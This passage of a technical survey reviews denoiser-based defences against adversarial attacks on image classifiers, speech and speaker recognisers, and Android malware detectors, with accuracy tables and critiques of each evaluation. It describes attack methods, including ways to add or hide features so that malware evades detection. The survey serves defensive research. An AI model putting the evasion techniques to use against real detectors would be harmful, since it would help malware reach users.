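| Study | Classifier | Trained autoencoder: clean | Trained autoencoder: PGD | Trained classifier: clean | Trained classifier: PGD |
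|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xiao and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 99.1% | 94.8% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| Li, Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 63.5% | 43.6% | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 99.10% | 90.29% | 99.10% | 88.81% |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 80.06% | 45.34% | 81.49% | 45.89% |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 78.22% | 42.94% | 71.95% | 39.73% |
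| Vaishnavi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small network | 79.60% | 45.16% | 69.48% | 36.40% |

These results are far better than the guided denoiser's, which were 1.3% on MNIST and 9.7% on CIFAR-10 when Li, Xiao and colleagues attacked it in the same way. But with the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier, the autoencoder did no better than ordinary adversarial training. It helped the weaker classifiers, probably because adversarial training needs a large network and the autoencoder supplied the missing capacity. The three protected CIFAR-10 classifiers were within about 2.5 percentage points of one another under PGD, which suggests that their robustness came mostly from the autoencoder.

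The PGD results mostly pass the checks. In the tests of AdvAE on CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy more than single-step FGSM did (to 43.6% compared with 50.8%), and white-box attacks reduced it more than black-box ones. Vaishnavi and colleagues ran the more thorough test, with 50 random starting points per digit and 10 per photograph, and counted an image as correct only if every attempt failed. The attacks on AdvAE used the same PGD settings as its training, which Carlini and colleagues advise against because a defence can become tuned to one attack.

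AdvAE's result against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST is less convincing. Li, Xiao and colleagues report 82.7% accuracy even though the attack had no distance limit, so it must have stopped too early. The same attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%.

### Moving a trained autoencoder to another classifier

Both groups hoped to train one autoencoder and then place it in front of classifiers that had not been used in its training. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that this worked fairly well on MNIST. Under end-to-end PGD, accuracy was 94.8% with the original classifier, between 88.2% and 90.9% with three other convolutional ones, and 71.8% with a network that had no convolutional layers. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised the last figure to 85.4%.

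Vaishnavi and colleagues had more trouble, and their comparison of training objectives helps explain why. They trained one autoencoder only to make the classifier label images correctly, another only to reproduce the clean image from the attacked one, and a third to do both. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Training objective | MNIST, original classifier, PGD | MNIST, new classifier, clean | MNIST, new classifier, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, original classifier, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, new classifier, clean | Fashion-MNIST, new classifier, PGD |
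|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90.44% | 28.75% | 11.85% | 68.29% | 33.60% | 22.54% |
| Clean image | 89.20% | 98.21% | 82.17% | 21.87% | 88.38% | 28.71% |
| Both | 91.13% | 98.12% | 85.33% | 63.98% | 74.44% | 49.67% |

The autoencoder trained only for correct classification produced outputs that people couldn't recognise as digits or clothes. These outputs were specific to its own classifiers, so a new classifier did poorly on them, even when the original images were clean. It isn't clear why this didn't happen with AdvAE on MNIST, where training also had no reconstruction term.

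The model in the "clean image" row is the closest to a true denoising autoencoder in either study, with end-to-end attacks as the corruption. It did well on digits, but its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under PGD was only 21.87%, compared with 68.29% for the model trained on correct answers. Most of the robustness on Fashion-MNIST therefore came from adversarial training rather than from learning to denoise. On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues could not get any version to protect a new classifier.

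### A robust classifier behind an autoencoder

In the 2025 conference paper *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues trained a very small, plain autoencoder on clean images without adding any corruption. They then froze it and adversarially trained the classifier behind it. The autoencoder is meant to pull attacked images back towards the manifold of ordinary images.

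The reported gains are enormous. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18 classifier at an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.75% | 58.72% | 53.51% | 48.45% |
| Adversarial training with autoencoder | 82.34% | 79.21% | 82.19% | 82.20% |

The second row shows nearly every warning sign. Single-step FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD or AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack should be the strongest of the three. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.14 percentage points below clean accuracy, and with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the two figures were identical at 81.78%. In one system, the class with the lowest accuracy scored 70.60% on clean images and 71.10% under PGD.

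Transferred attacks also lowered accuracy far more than the main attacks did. When Li, Yin and colleagues made PGD examples on a separate network, accuracy with the autoencoder fell to 61.13%, about the same as the 61.27% without it. After longer training, accuracy with the autoencoder was 63.46%.

The most likely explanation is that the main attacks did not take the autoencoder into account, although masked gradients could produce the same pattern. Li, Yin and colleagues concede that the autoencoder must stay hidden, because an attacker who targeted it and the classifier together would greatly weaken its effect. They argue that the AutoAttack score shows resistance to attackers who query the system, since AutoAttack includes a query-based method, but this follows only if the queries also went through the autoencoder.

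Their remedies are to choose the autoencoder at random from a large group and to keep spares in case an attacker identifies the one in use. MagNet used a similar strategy, which failed because one image could fool many autoencoders at once.

### Which results outsiders have tested

The low figures for MagNet and the guided denoiser come from independent re-attacks. Li, Xiao and colleagues also re-attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Finding that image takes a long search, and gradients vanish through it. They used BPDA with the identity function in place of the search, which reduced accuracy on MNIST from 92.2% on clean digits to 44.0% under PGD.

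The figures for APuDAE, AdvAE, AAA, the five-option defence and manifold projection come from their designers' own attacks, as do Le's figures for the resizing method. The comparison by Hlihor and colleagues has no outside check either. None of these was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The AdvAE and AAA results support each other to some extent, since two groups used nearly the same training method on CIFAR-10 and measured 43.6% and 45.34% under PGD with ResNet classifiers. That agreement makes a simple error in either experiment less likely, but because both groups relied on PGD, it is only weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

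## Speech recognition and speaker recognition

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and a speaker recogniser works out who is talking. Researchers have defended both with denoisers and similar preprocessors. How well these defences work depends, as much as it does for images, on whether the attacker can compute gradients through the preprocessor. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021), a speaker recogniser was 99.5% accurate when the attacker couldn't do this and 0.8% accurate when the attacker could.

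### Waveforms, spectrograms and budgets

A digital speech recording is stored as a waveform, a list of numbers that represent the air pressure at the microphone, often sampled 16,000 times a second. The values usually run from −1 to 1. Most speech systems convert the waveform into a spectrogram by cutting it into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and calculating how strong each frequency is in each slice. A neural network can then process the resulting grid of time and frequency much as it would an image.

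The attacker changes the waveform. The conversion to a spectrogram is differentiable, so gradients pass back through it. A denoiser can work on either the waveform or the spectrogram.

Ten seconds of speech contain about 160,000 samples. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who shifts every sample in the worst direction can change a unit's weighted sum about 400 times as much as random noise of the same size typically would, compared with 28 times for an MNIST digit.

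Some audio studies state the budget as an L∞ limit on amplitude, so that 0.01 means one hundredth of the loudest possible value. Speech samples are mostly close to zero, which makes a budget of 0.1 very noticeable. Others use the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( power of the speech / power of the change )

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means that the attack makes a smaller change to the speech. The speech has 100 times the power of the change at 20 dB and 1,000 times at 30 dB.

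Neither measure predicts exactly what a person will hear. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in pitch and time, an effect called masking. An attacker can calculate how much noise each part of the spectrogram will hide and put the changes where they will be hidden.

### Spoiling a transcript or choosing it

The usual score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

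S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. Two wrong words in a six-word sentence give an error rate of 33%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%.

An attacker may want only to spoil the transcript, or may want the recogniser to output a particular sentence, such as an order to transfer money. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, measure the word error rate against both what the speaker said and the sentence the attacker chose. The first rate is high when the attack spoils the transcript, and the second is low when the recogniser outputs the attacker's sentence, so a defence should keep the first low and the second high.

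Attacks meant to make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence often produce nonsense instead. Many of the figures below come from these failed attacks and may understate the threat from an attacker who only wants to cause errors, because that attacker would optimise directly for output that differs from the true transcript.

### Which of these defences are denoising autoencoders

The closest match to a denoising autoencoder is a variational autoencoder that Joshi, Villalba and colleagues trained on speech with added noise and reverberation. It compresses the spectrogram of the corrupted speech and predicts the spectrogram of the original.

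DEMUCS and Conv-TasNet come from speech enhancement, the field that cleans up phone calls and hearing-aid signals. They were designed for human listeners, but they too learn to turn corrupted waveforms into clean ones, so they fit the broad definition of a denoising autoencoder.

Unlike a denoising autoencoder, a vocoder learns to rebuild a waveform from a spectrogram of the same recording, with no corruption to remove. It works as a purifier because the spectrogram leaves out some of the information in the waveform, which may include the attacker's changes.

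### A perceptual denoiser against an attack without gradients

Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, started with a public version of DEMUCS, which has an encoder and decoder with U-Net connections between them. They trained it further on speech with added white and pink noise, at ratios from 18 to 30 dB. With y for the clean recording and ŷ for the denoiser's output, the loss was

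L = 0.45 · ( ‖y − ŷ‖₁ + L_spec(y, ŷ) + D(y, ŷ) )

The first term compares the waveforms. The second compares spectrograms at three resolutions, because short slices show when a sound occurs and long slices show its pitch more precisely. At each resolution, with S for the strengths in the spectrogram and T for a normalising constant, it adds

‖S(y) − S(ŷ)‖ / ‖S(y)‖ + (1/T) · ‖log S(y) − log S(ŷ)‖₁

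The logarithm gives quiet sounds more influence. The last term, D, compares the two recordings' internal features in a separate network trained on people's judgements of whether two recordings sounded the same. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues also compared internal features, but took them from the classifier it was protecting.

The test used the Kenansville attack, which splits speech into its component frequencies and deletes the weak ones, without using the recogniser's gradients. The table gives word error rates for DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. Lower signal-to-noise ratios mean stronger attacks.

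| Defence | No attack | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.92% | 11.35% | 14.81% | 27.69% | 56.53% | 83.38% |
| MP3 compression | 13.08% | 17.08% | 22.74% | 36.22% | 62.59% | 85.19% |
| Public DEMUCS | 9.99% | 11.17% | 13.81% | 21.73% | 43.46% | 70.42% |
| DEMUCS with perceptual loss | 10.03% | 10.82% | 12.59% | 19.93% | 42.04% | 71.31% |

The denoiser added almost no errors on clean speech. It removed 44% of the errors the attack added at 20 dB, but only 16% at 10 dB. Most of the gain came from the public model. The rest may not be due to the perceptual loss, because Sreeram and colleagues also changed the training noise and report no version trained on the new noise without that loss.

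The Kenansville attack does not use gradients, so these results measure how robust the system is to a fixed kind of distortion. Sreeram and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work.

A denoiser trained on ordinary noise may not help at all against changes computed from gradients. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) applied FRCRN, another speech enhancer, to recordings altered to mislead speaker recognisers. One set of alterations came from MI-FGSM, an iterative form of FGSM with momentum. After denoising, the error rates and sound quality were about the same as before, even though the attack did not target the denoiser.

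### A denoiser trained on stored attacks

Joshi, Kataria and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet to remove adversarial perturbations instead of ordinary noise. They ran PGD against their recogniser with several perturbation limits, for between 10 and 200 steps, and stored the attacked recordings. The denoiser learned to recover the original from each attacked recording, using the same kind of multi-resolution spectrogram loss as Sreeram and colleagues.

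They expected an end-to-end attack to break this denoiser, so they also fine-tuned it on new attacks computed through the denoiser and recogniser together. One version updated both networks, while the other froze the recogniser and updated only the denoiser, which is essentially the AdvAE method from the image studies.

The table gives word error rates against the true transcript for 100 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. PGD-7 takes seven steps. Every attack passed through the whole system, including any denoiser. All the defended systems also add a little random noise (standard deviation 0.001).

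| System | No attack | FGSM, 0.001 | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD-7, 0.001 | PGD-7, 0.01 | PGD-7, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53% | 7.22% | 11.56% | 74.84% | 25.89% | 63.63% | 95.71% |
| Random noise only | 4.66% | 10.43% | 13.12% | 79.23% | 10.48% | 65.68% | 94.73% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.95% | 5.95% | 21.65% | 81.72% | 5.90% | 40.61% | 92.64% |
| Recogniser fine-tuned, no denoiser | 4.73% | 5.70% | 20.48% | 82.30% | 5.90% | 40.42% | 93.71% |
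| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned | 5.22% | 5.70% | 6.00% | 21.40% | 5.22% | 12.19% | 78.99% |
| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.64% | 6.24% | 9.65% | 90.05% | 6.39% | 10.29% | 65.29% |

At a budget of 0.001, the denoiser trained on stored attacks reduced the error rate under PGD-7 from 25.89% to 5.90%, although random noise alone reduced it to 10.48%. At 0.01 the denoiser broke down, with an error rate of 40.61% under PGD-7 and nearly twice the undefended system's error rate under FGSM. Fine-tuning on end-to-end attacks largely fixed this. At 0.1 most of the systems failed, but people can easily hear changes of that size.

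A seven-step attack is weak, and none of these attacks made the system transcribe the attacker's sentence, so Joshi, Kataria and colleagues also ran PGD for 500 steps. In the next table, "true" is the error rate measured against what the speaker said, and "target" is the error rate measured against the attacker's sentence.

| System | True, budget 0.01 | Target, budget 0.01 | True, budget 0.1 | Target, budget 0.1 |
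|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.81% | 40.71% | 100.59% | 16.47% |
| Random noise only | 101.41% | 16.37% | 101.22% | 17.19% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 94.05% | 55.40% | 92.44% | 71.96% |
| Recogniser fine-tuned, no denoiser | 68.84% | 91.07% | 101.95% | 10.03% |
| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned | 62.36% | 97.94% | 96.25% | 48.92% |
| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 25.40% | 100.05% | 82.84% | 93.23% |

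Under a 500-step attack at 0.01, the denoiser trained on stored attacks was almost useless, with a word error rate of 94.05%. The version with a frozen recogniser did best by far, at 25.40%. That is still two and a half times its error under a seven-step attack, so a longer or better attack might raise the error further.

The target figures are less reliable. At 0.01, the attack came closer to its target sentence on the system with random noise (16.37%) than on the undefended one (40.71%). Adding noise shouldn't make the attack easier, so the attack on the undefended system had probably not converged.

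Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) also tested this method in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They trained a Conv-TasNet denoiser on stored attacks against a classifier of spoken digits, then attacked the two networks together at a perturbation budget of 0.002. Accuracy was 98% on clean recordings, 13% under ten steps of PGD and 1% under 70. After fine-tuning with the classifier frozen, the figures were 90%, 52% and 41%. As in the earlier result, the denoiser alone failed under attack and fine-tuning helped substantially. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and fine-tuned this one for only 1,000 steps, so it may be able to exceed 41%.

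### A vocoder the attacker can or cannot see through

Joshi, Villalba and colleagues tested their denoising variational autoencoder and a vocoder, Parallel WaveGAN, on identifying a speaker from among 40 people. They attacked each preprocessor in two ways. In the "hidden" attack, the attacker could run recordings through the preprocessor but not differentiate it, and used BPDA, the substitute-gradient method described earlier. In the "visible" attack, the attacker computed exact gradients through both the preprocessor and the speaker classifier.

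The table gives accuracy under BIM at several budgets and under a Carlini-Wagner attack. The defence in the last column adds loud random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to each recording before passing it to a recogniser trained on noisy speech. It uses no preprocessing network.

| Attack | No defence | Vocoder, hidden | Vocoder, visible | Autoencoder, hidden | Autoencoder, visible | Random noise |
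|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| BIM, 0.0001 | 83.4% | 99.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| BIM, 0.001 | 2.3% | 99.7% | 36.4% | 67.2% | 35.3% | 97.8% |
| BIM, 0.01 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 97.7% |
| BIM, 0.1 | 0.0% | 97.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 18.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.4% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 96.9% |

The vocoder looks nearly perfect against the hidden attack, even at a budget of 0.1, but it fails against the visible attack at 0.01, where the autoencoder does no better. Both still help against very small changes, raising accuracy from 2.3% to about 36% at a budget of 0.001.

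The hidden attack probably failed on the vocoder because BPDA was a bad fit. The attacker treated the vocoder as if it returned its input unchanged. But the vocoder rebuilds the waveform from a spectrogram that records the strength of each frequency and not its phase, so the result can sound the same while its individual values differ. A gradient computed for the rebuilt waveform may then point the wrong way when applied to the original. The autoencoder outputs a spectrogram that lines up with its input, and attacks using the same approximation did much more damage to it.

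The Carlini-Wagner figures are too high for an attack with no distance limit, probably because Joshi, Villalba and colleagues allowed it only ten steps in its inner loop. The FGSM results are even less informative, because the undefended recogniser's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 93.4% as the perturbation budget grew from 0.001 to 0.1.

Random noise did better than either network against a fully informed attacker. Adding the vocoder after the noise lowered accuracy under the visible BIM attack at 0.01 from 97.7% to 86.7%. The noise results may be too optimistic because the paper describes no attack that averages gradients over many random draws. Proofs are available for this kind of defence, called randomised smoothing, but they are separate from these measured results.

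The visible vocoder also did poorly at speaker verification, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. The usual score is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common; guessing gives 50%. BIM with a budget of 0.0001 raised the rate from 2.20% to 48.89% without a defence, and to 23.98% with the vocoder. At a budget of 0.001, the rate was 50% with or without the vocoder. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut this to 27.89%, but raised the rate on unaltered recordings to 21.29%, too high for the system to be useful for checking identities.

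Many of the same researchers tested the vocoder on speech recognition in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021). They used it to defend a DeepSpeech 2 model trained on noisy recordings, and compared an attacker without access to the vocoder with one who could differentiate through it. PGD again took seven steps. The "imperceptible" attack uses masking to hide its changes and tries to make the system transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker.

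| Attack and measure | No defence | Noise in training only | With vocoder, hidden | With vocoder, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9% | 13.2% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| PGD, 0.0001 | 15.2% | 22.4% | 30.4% | 32.9% |
| PGD, 0.001 | 46.4% | 30.1% | 31.4% | 44.2% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 32.1% | 76.7% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 111.5% | 118.7% | 99.7% | 124.5% |
| Imperceptible, error against true transcript | 102.4% | 97.2% | 37.2% | 97.6% |
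| Imperceptible, error against target sentence | 5.1% | 82.6% | 102.4% | 93.0% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the error rate rose from 32.1% to 76.7% when the attacker could see the vocoder. At a budget of 0.001, the error rate was 44.2% with the vocoder visible, compared with 30.1% for training on noise without a vocoder.

Żelasko and colleagues stress that even the informed attacker couldn't force the chosen sentence, since the error rate measured against that sentence was 93.0%. Training on noise accounts for most of that protection, as it alone raised the rate from 5.1% to 82.6%. They tuned the imperceptible attack for the undefended recogniser, with at most 125 steps in total, so an attacker who tuned it for the defended system might do better.

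Their best defended recogniser was Espresso, which was also more accurate. With the vocoder hidden, its word error rate under the imperceptible attack was only 15.8%. They did not run the visible attack on Espresso because that attack needed too much computation.

Neither study tested the grey-box attack that defeated MagNet. An attacker could easily train copies of the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder and attack those, because both studies used its public code. The high scores for the hidden vocoder apply only to attackers who don't train such copies.

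### Adding noise and removing it again

Wu and colleagues proposed AudioPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps. AudioPure adds a little noise to the recording to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with the model. Three steps worked well against small attacks.

Wu and colleagues attacked the whole AudioPure system using gradients computed through the denoising steps. On spoken digits, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.002, compared with 71% for adversarial training and 1% for no defence. Its accuracy on clean audio was 97%. Under an L2 version of the attack, AudioPure again scored 84% and adversarial training scored 65%. Averaging the attack's gradients over several random draws made little difference. Denoising the waveform was more effective than denoising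 spectrograms, as a similar model applied to spectrograms scored only 49% under the L2 attack.

Some of the results for larger budgets look suspicious. With ten denoising steps, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 67% at a budget of 0.002 and 63% at 0.016, a drop of only four points for an eightfold increase in budget. With five steps, accuracy fell from 82% at 0.01 to zero at 0.05, as expected when an attack works. The task was also easy, with only ten possible answers. On a second set of spoken keywords, AudioPure scored 61% under ten-step PGD. Whole sentences are harder still, and *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) reports that purifying them with a diffusion model made the recogniser worse on clean speech.

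The denoising may contribute little to the protection. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, ran AudioPure with and without its denoising steps on recordings attacked with 50 steps of MI-FGSM. The equal error rates were very close, so adding noise provided most of the protection. This fits the earlier finding that random noise beat both the vocoder and the denoising autoencoder.

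Bai and colleagues therefore replaced the random noise with noise that is partly learned. A network looks at the recording x and predicts a direction u(x) of length one, and the system mixes this with Gaussian noise z:

n = λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · z

It then adds a weighted amount of n to the recording. Training adjusts the network so that the speaker recogniser matches both clean and attacked recordings to the original speaker. An optional denoiser afterwards serves mainly to make the result more pleasant to hear. Bai and colleagues report that the method improves robustness even when the attacker takes the defence into account. The method processes a second of audio in about 0.014 seconds. AudioPure took about one second in tests by Wu and colleagues, but those tests used different hardware and a different task.

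### Attacking the denoiser itself

An attacker may need to target only the denoiser. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four public speech denoisers without a recogniser, trying to make them turn clear speech into gibberish. One was DEMUCS, the design that Sreeram and colleagues had used as a defence.

For a denoiser g, an input x and the clean speech y, the attack looks for a change δ that solves

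minimise STOI( g(x + δ), y ), with δ below the masking threshold everywhere

STOI is a standard formula for estimating how intelligible speech is, and an undamaged recording scores 1. After each PGD step, the attack reduces any part of δ that exceeds the loudness limit for its place in the spectrogram. Schwarzer and colleagues set this limit 12 dB below the level at which hearing models predict people would notice it.

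The table shows how much each denoiser raised or lowered the STOI score of its input, averaged over 20 recordings with mild background noise and some echo. Each attack ran for 5,000 steps.

| Denoiser | Parameters | Change in STOI, no attack | Change in STOI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMUCS | 33.5 million | +0.031 | −1.082 |
| FRCRN | 10.3 million | +0.057 | −1.034 |
| MP-SENet | 2.3 million | +0.036 | −1.258 |
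| Full-SubNet+ | 8.7 million | +0.035 | −0.338 |

Full-SubNet+ appears more robust only because its gradients often grew to 10³⁰ or more, which disrupted the attack. This is gradient masking, and a different attack might get around it.

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then listened to clips from the other three models, with the attack another 4 dB quieter. They transcribed the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising, but got almost none of the words after it. Their accuracy on the denoised attacked recordings was at least 45 percentage points lower than on either the attacked recordings before denoising or the denoised clean recordings.

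The listeners correctly told attacked recordings from untouched ones 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test used only 12 pairs of clips and the results varied a lot between people. The changes were clearly hard to hear, but it is less certain that they were inaudible.

A denoiser in front of a speech recogniser can therefore add a weakness, because an attack can make it pass noise to the recogniser even when a person can still follow the speech. The attacker has to know the recording in advance, though, and a single change meant to work on many recordings did little damage unless people could hear it. Adding Gaussian noise as a defence helped somewhat, but only at levels that also harmed normal performance, and the attack had not been designed to overcome it.

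Schwarzer and colleagues could not make the denoisers output a chosen sentence. Some attacks scored well on STOI, a measure of intelligibility, but listeners heard at most a faint, robotic trace of the target. However, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) used hidden noise to make speech enhancers produce speech with an entirely different meaning in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* Diffusion models that sample at random were harder to attack.

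The attacks by Schwarzer and colleagues also failed to transfer between denoisers. Changes made for one model left the other three working normally, and even changes made for two versions of DEMUCS together did only minor damage to a third. These results give more support to keeping weights secret than the MagNet result does. But the attack on MagNet used 32 copies instead of two, and Schwarzer and colleagues kept their changes very quiet. Their attacks also aimed to ruin the sound, and such attacks may transfer less well than ones that only have to fool a recogniser.

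## Malware detection: binary features and the early studies

Unlike a small change to a photograph, a change to a single line of a program can stop it from working. Most of the detectors in this section also work from a long list of yes-or-no features of a program rather than the program itself. Both facts restrict what an attacker can do, and the binary features rule out the Gaussian noise that many image denoisers train on.

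### Turning a program into 0s and 1s

An Android app is a package containing compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares what the app needs from the phone. Software prepares the app for a detector by checking the package against a fixed list of features and recording a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent. Typical features are permission to send text messages, use of the camera, calls to sensitive system functions (API calls) and network addresses in the code. In *HashTran-DNN*, Li, Baral and colleagues (2018) found 519,550 features in about 98,000 apps and kept 13,596 after discarding the rare ones.

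Adding features to an app is easier than removing them. An app can request a permission it never uses, or contain code that calls a system function but never runs. Deleting a declaration from the manifest may break the app, because Android ignores whatever the manifest leaves out. Li, Baral and colleagues therefore let their attacker add only 11,863 of the 13,596 features and remove none. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) also allowed some removals. For example, an attacker can hide an API call by encrypting the function's name and decrypting it only when the app runs.

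Features also depend on one another. Some feature lists record every sequence of two or three consecutive API calls, so inserting one call changes several entries. An attacker who finds a feature vector that fools the detector still has to build a working program that produces it, which may be impossible.

Li, Li and colleagues altered ten malicious apps and ran them in an emulator. Five then failed to run, but two of those had not worked before the changes, so the attack broke three of the eight working apps. Li, Baral and colleagues had more success with an attacker who only added features. They rebuilt 496 of 500 apps and ran 23 of them in a test environment. They also submitted the 23 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many commercial scanners, and at least ten scanners flagged each one. These detections support the claim that the apps were still malicious, but they also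 mean that the attacks had not fooled those scanners.

For binary features, the natural measure of distance is L0, the number of features changed. An L∞ budget is useless because changing a 0 to a 1 is a change of size 1, so any smaller budget allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows all of them.

### Replacing Gaussian noise

If a researcher adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a vector of 0s and 1s, the entries become values such as 0.07 and 1.12, which no program could produce. A denoiser can remove this noise by rounding each entry to 0 or 1. Rounding fails only when the noise pushes an entry past 0.5, which happens to about one entry in 3.5 million. The denoiser can therefore succeed without learning which permissions and API calls usually occur together. It would then not help against an attacker who changes a 0 to a 1, because rounding leaves that change in place.

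Salt-and-pepper noise suits this data better because the corrupted vector still contains only 0s and 1s. Each app lacks most of the features on the list, so random flips mostly add features, as real attackers do. But random flips rarely change the features an attacker would choose, so some researchers also train on adversarial examples.

### HashTran-DNN

HashTran-DNN tries to lose the attacker's changes before they reach the classifier. It replaces the feature vector with a set of hashes, short summaries that usually stay the same when the input changes slightly. In the simpler version, each hash copies K features chosen at random and ignores the rest. If an attacker changes ε of the n features, a given hash stays the same with probability of about

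(1 − ε/n)ᴷ

With 13,596 features, ten changes and K = 128, each hash has a 91% chance of being unaffected. The system uses 256 hashes, so about 233 should be unaffected.

This counts only the unchanged hashes, and the other 23 may still be enough to change the classifier's output. It therefore does not guarantee robustness, although Li, Baral and colleagues say it does. In their tests, these hashes alone raised accuracy under one attack only from 58.40% to 64.12%. A second version adds small decision trees, each using about 116 randomly chosen features to sort the app into one of eight groups.

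The denoising autoencoder works on the hashes. During training, the system flips a small random share of their bits and the autoencoder learns to restore them. It shares its first layers with the classifier, and training minimises

classification loss + λ · reconstruction loss

The second term regularises the classifier by pushing the shared layers towards features that survive small corruptions. The classifier never receives the autoencoder's output, unlike in the f(g(x)) design of the image studies and of MalPurifier, the later Android defence. When the system is in use, the autoencoder also rejects inputs it reconstructs badly, an idea taken from MagNet. Li, Baral and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary apps in a validation set would pass.

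The dataset contained 49,829 malicious and 48,406 harmless apps from Koodous, an Android malware analysis platform. The researchers ran four attacks on their own ordinary neural network, then tried the modified apps on each defended system. The first two attacks were JSMA and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to binary features. The third, GD-KDE, follows the gradient while keeping the app close to typical harmless ones. The fourth, mimicry, copies the features of a harmless app, with no limit on how many it adds. For each malicious app, the researchers tried imitating 60 harmless ones and kept the version that best fooled their own network.

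The table compares HashTran-DNN with random feature nullification and adversarial training. Random feature nullification deletes a random share of the features, about 30% here, during both training and use. Adversarial training used JSMA examples with ten changes. The numbers in the column headings are the maximum number of features the attacker could add.

| Defence | No attack | JSMA, 10 | GD-KDE, 10 | GD-KDE, 30 | Carlini-Wagner, 10 | Carlini-Wagner, 30 | Mimicry |
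|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.50% | 58.40% | 51.11% | 0.61% | 57.34% | 5.55% | 13.00% |
| Random feature nullification | 91.93% | 68.72% | 68.42% | 12.17% | 70.87% | 35.71% | 26.14% |
| Adversarial training | 92.18% | 98.94% | 98.94% | 100.0% | 98.74% | 100.0% | 85.41% |
| HashTran-DNN, copied features | 92.28% | 94.35% | 89.92% | 96.17% | 92.14% | 99.80% | 88.31% |
| HashTran-DNN, decision trees | 91.73% | 96.98% | 95.16% | 93.55% | 97.18% | 93.35% | 92.94% |

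Adversarial training did best against the first three attacks, while HashTran-DNN did best against mimicry, without training on adversarial examples. The autoencoder helped most where the hashes were weak. With decision trees, accuracy against the first three attacks was between 93% and 96% before Li, Baral and colleagues added the autoencoder. Adding it raised accuracy under mimicry from 74.05% to 92.94%. With copied features, it raised accuracy under JSMA from 64.12% to 94.35%. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from rejecting odd inputs.

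Several accuracies are higher under attack than without one, and some rise as the attacker is allowed more changes. Both patterns were warning signs in the image studies, but there are harmless explanations here. The attacked apps were all malware that the attacker's own network had detected, so they were probably easier to detect than average. Larger changes are also easier to reject as unusual. An attacker allowed 30 changes could still stop at ten, so the lowest accuracy for each attack is the relevant one.

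Li, Baral and colleagues call their attacks grey-box because the attacker had the training data and the feature list. But the attacker's network had no hashes or autoencoder, so the attacks weren't designed to get past the defence. This is a much weaker test than the grey-box attack that broke MagNet. They left white-box attacks to future work. Copying features doesn't block gradients, and although decision trees do, an attacker could approximate the trees with a smooth function or try adding features one at a time.

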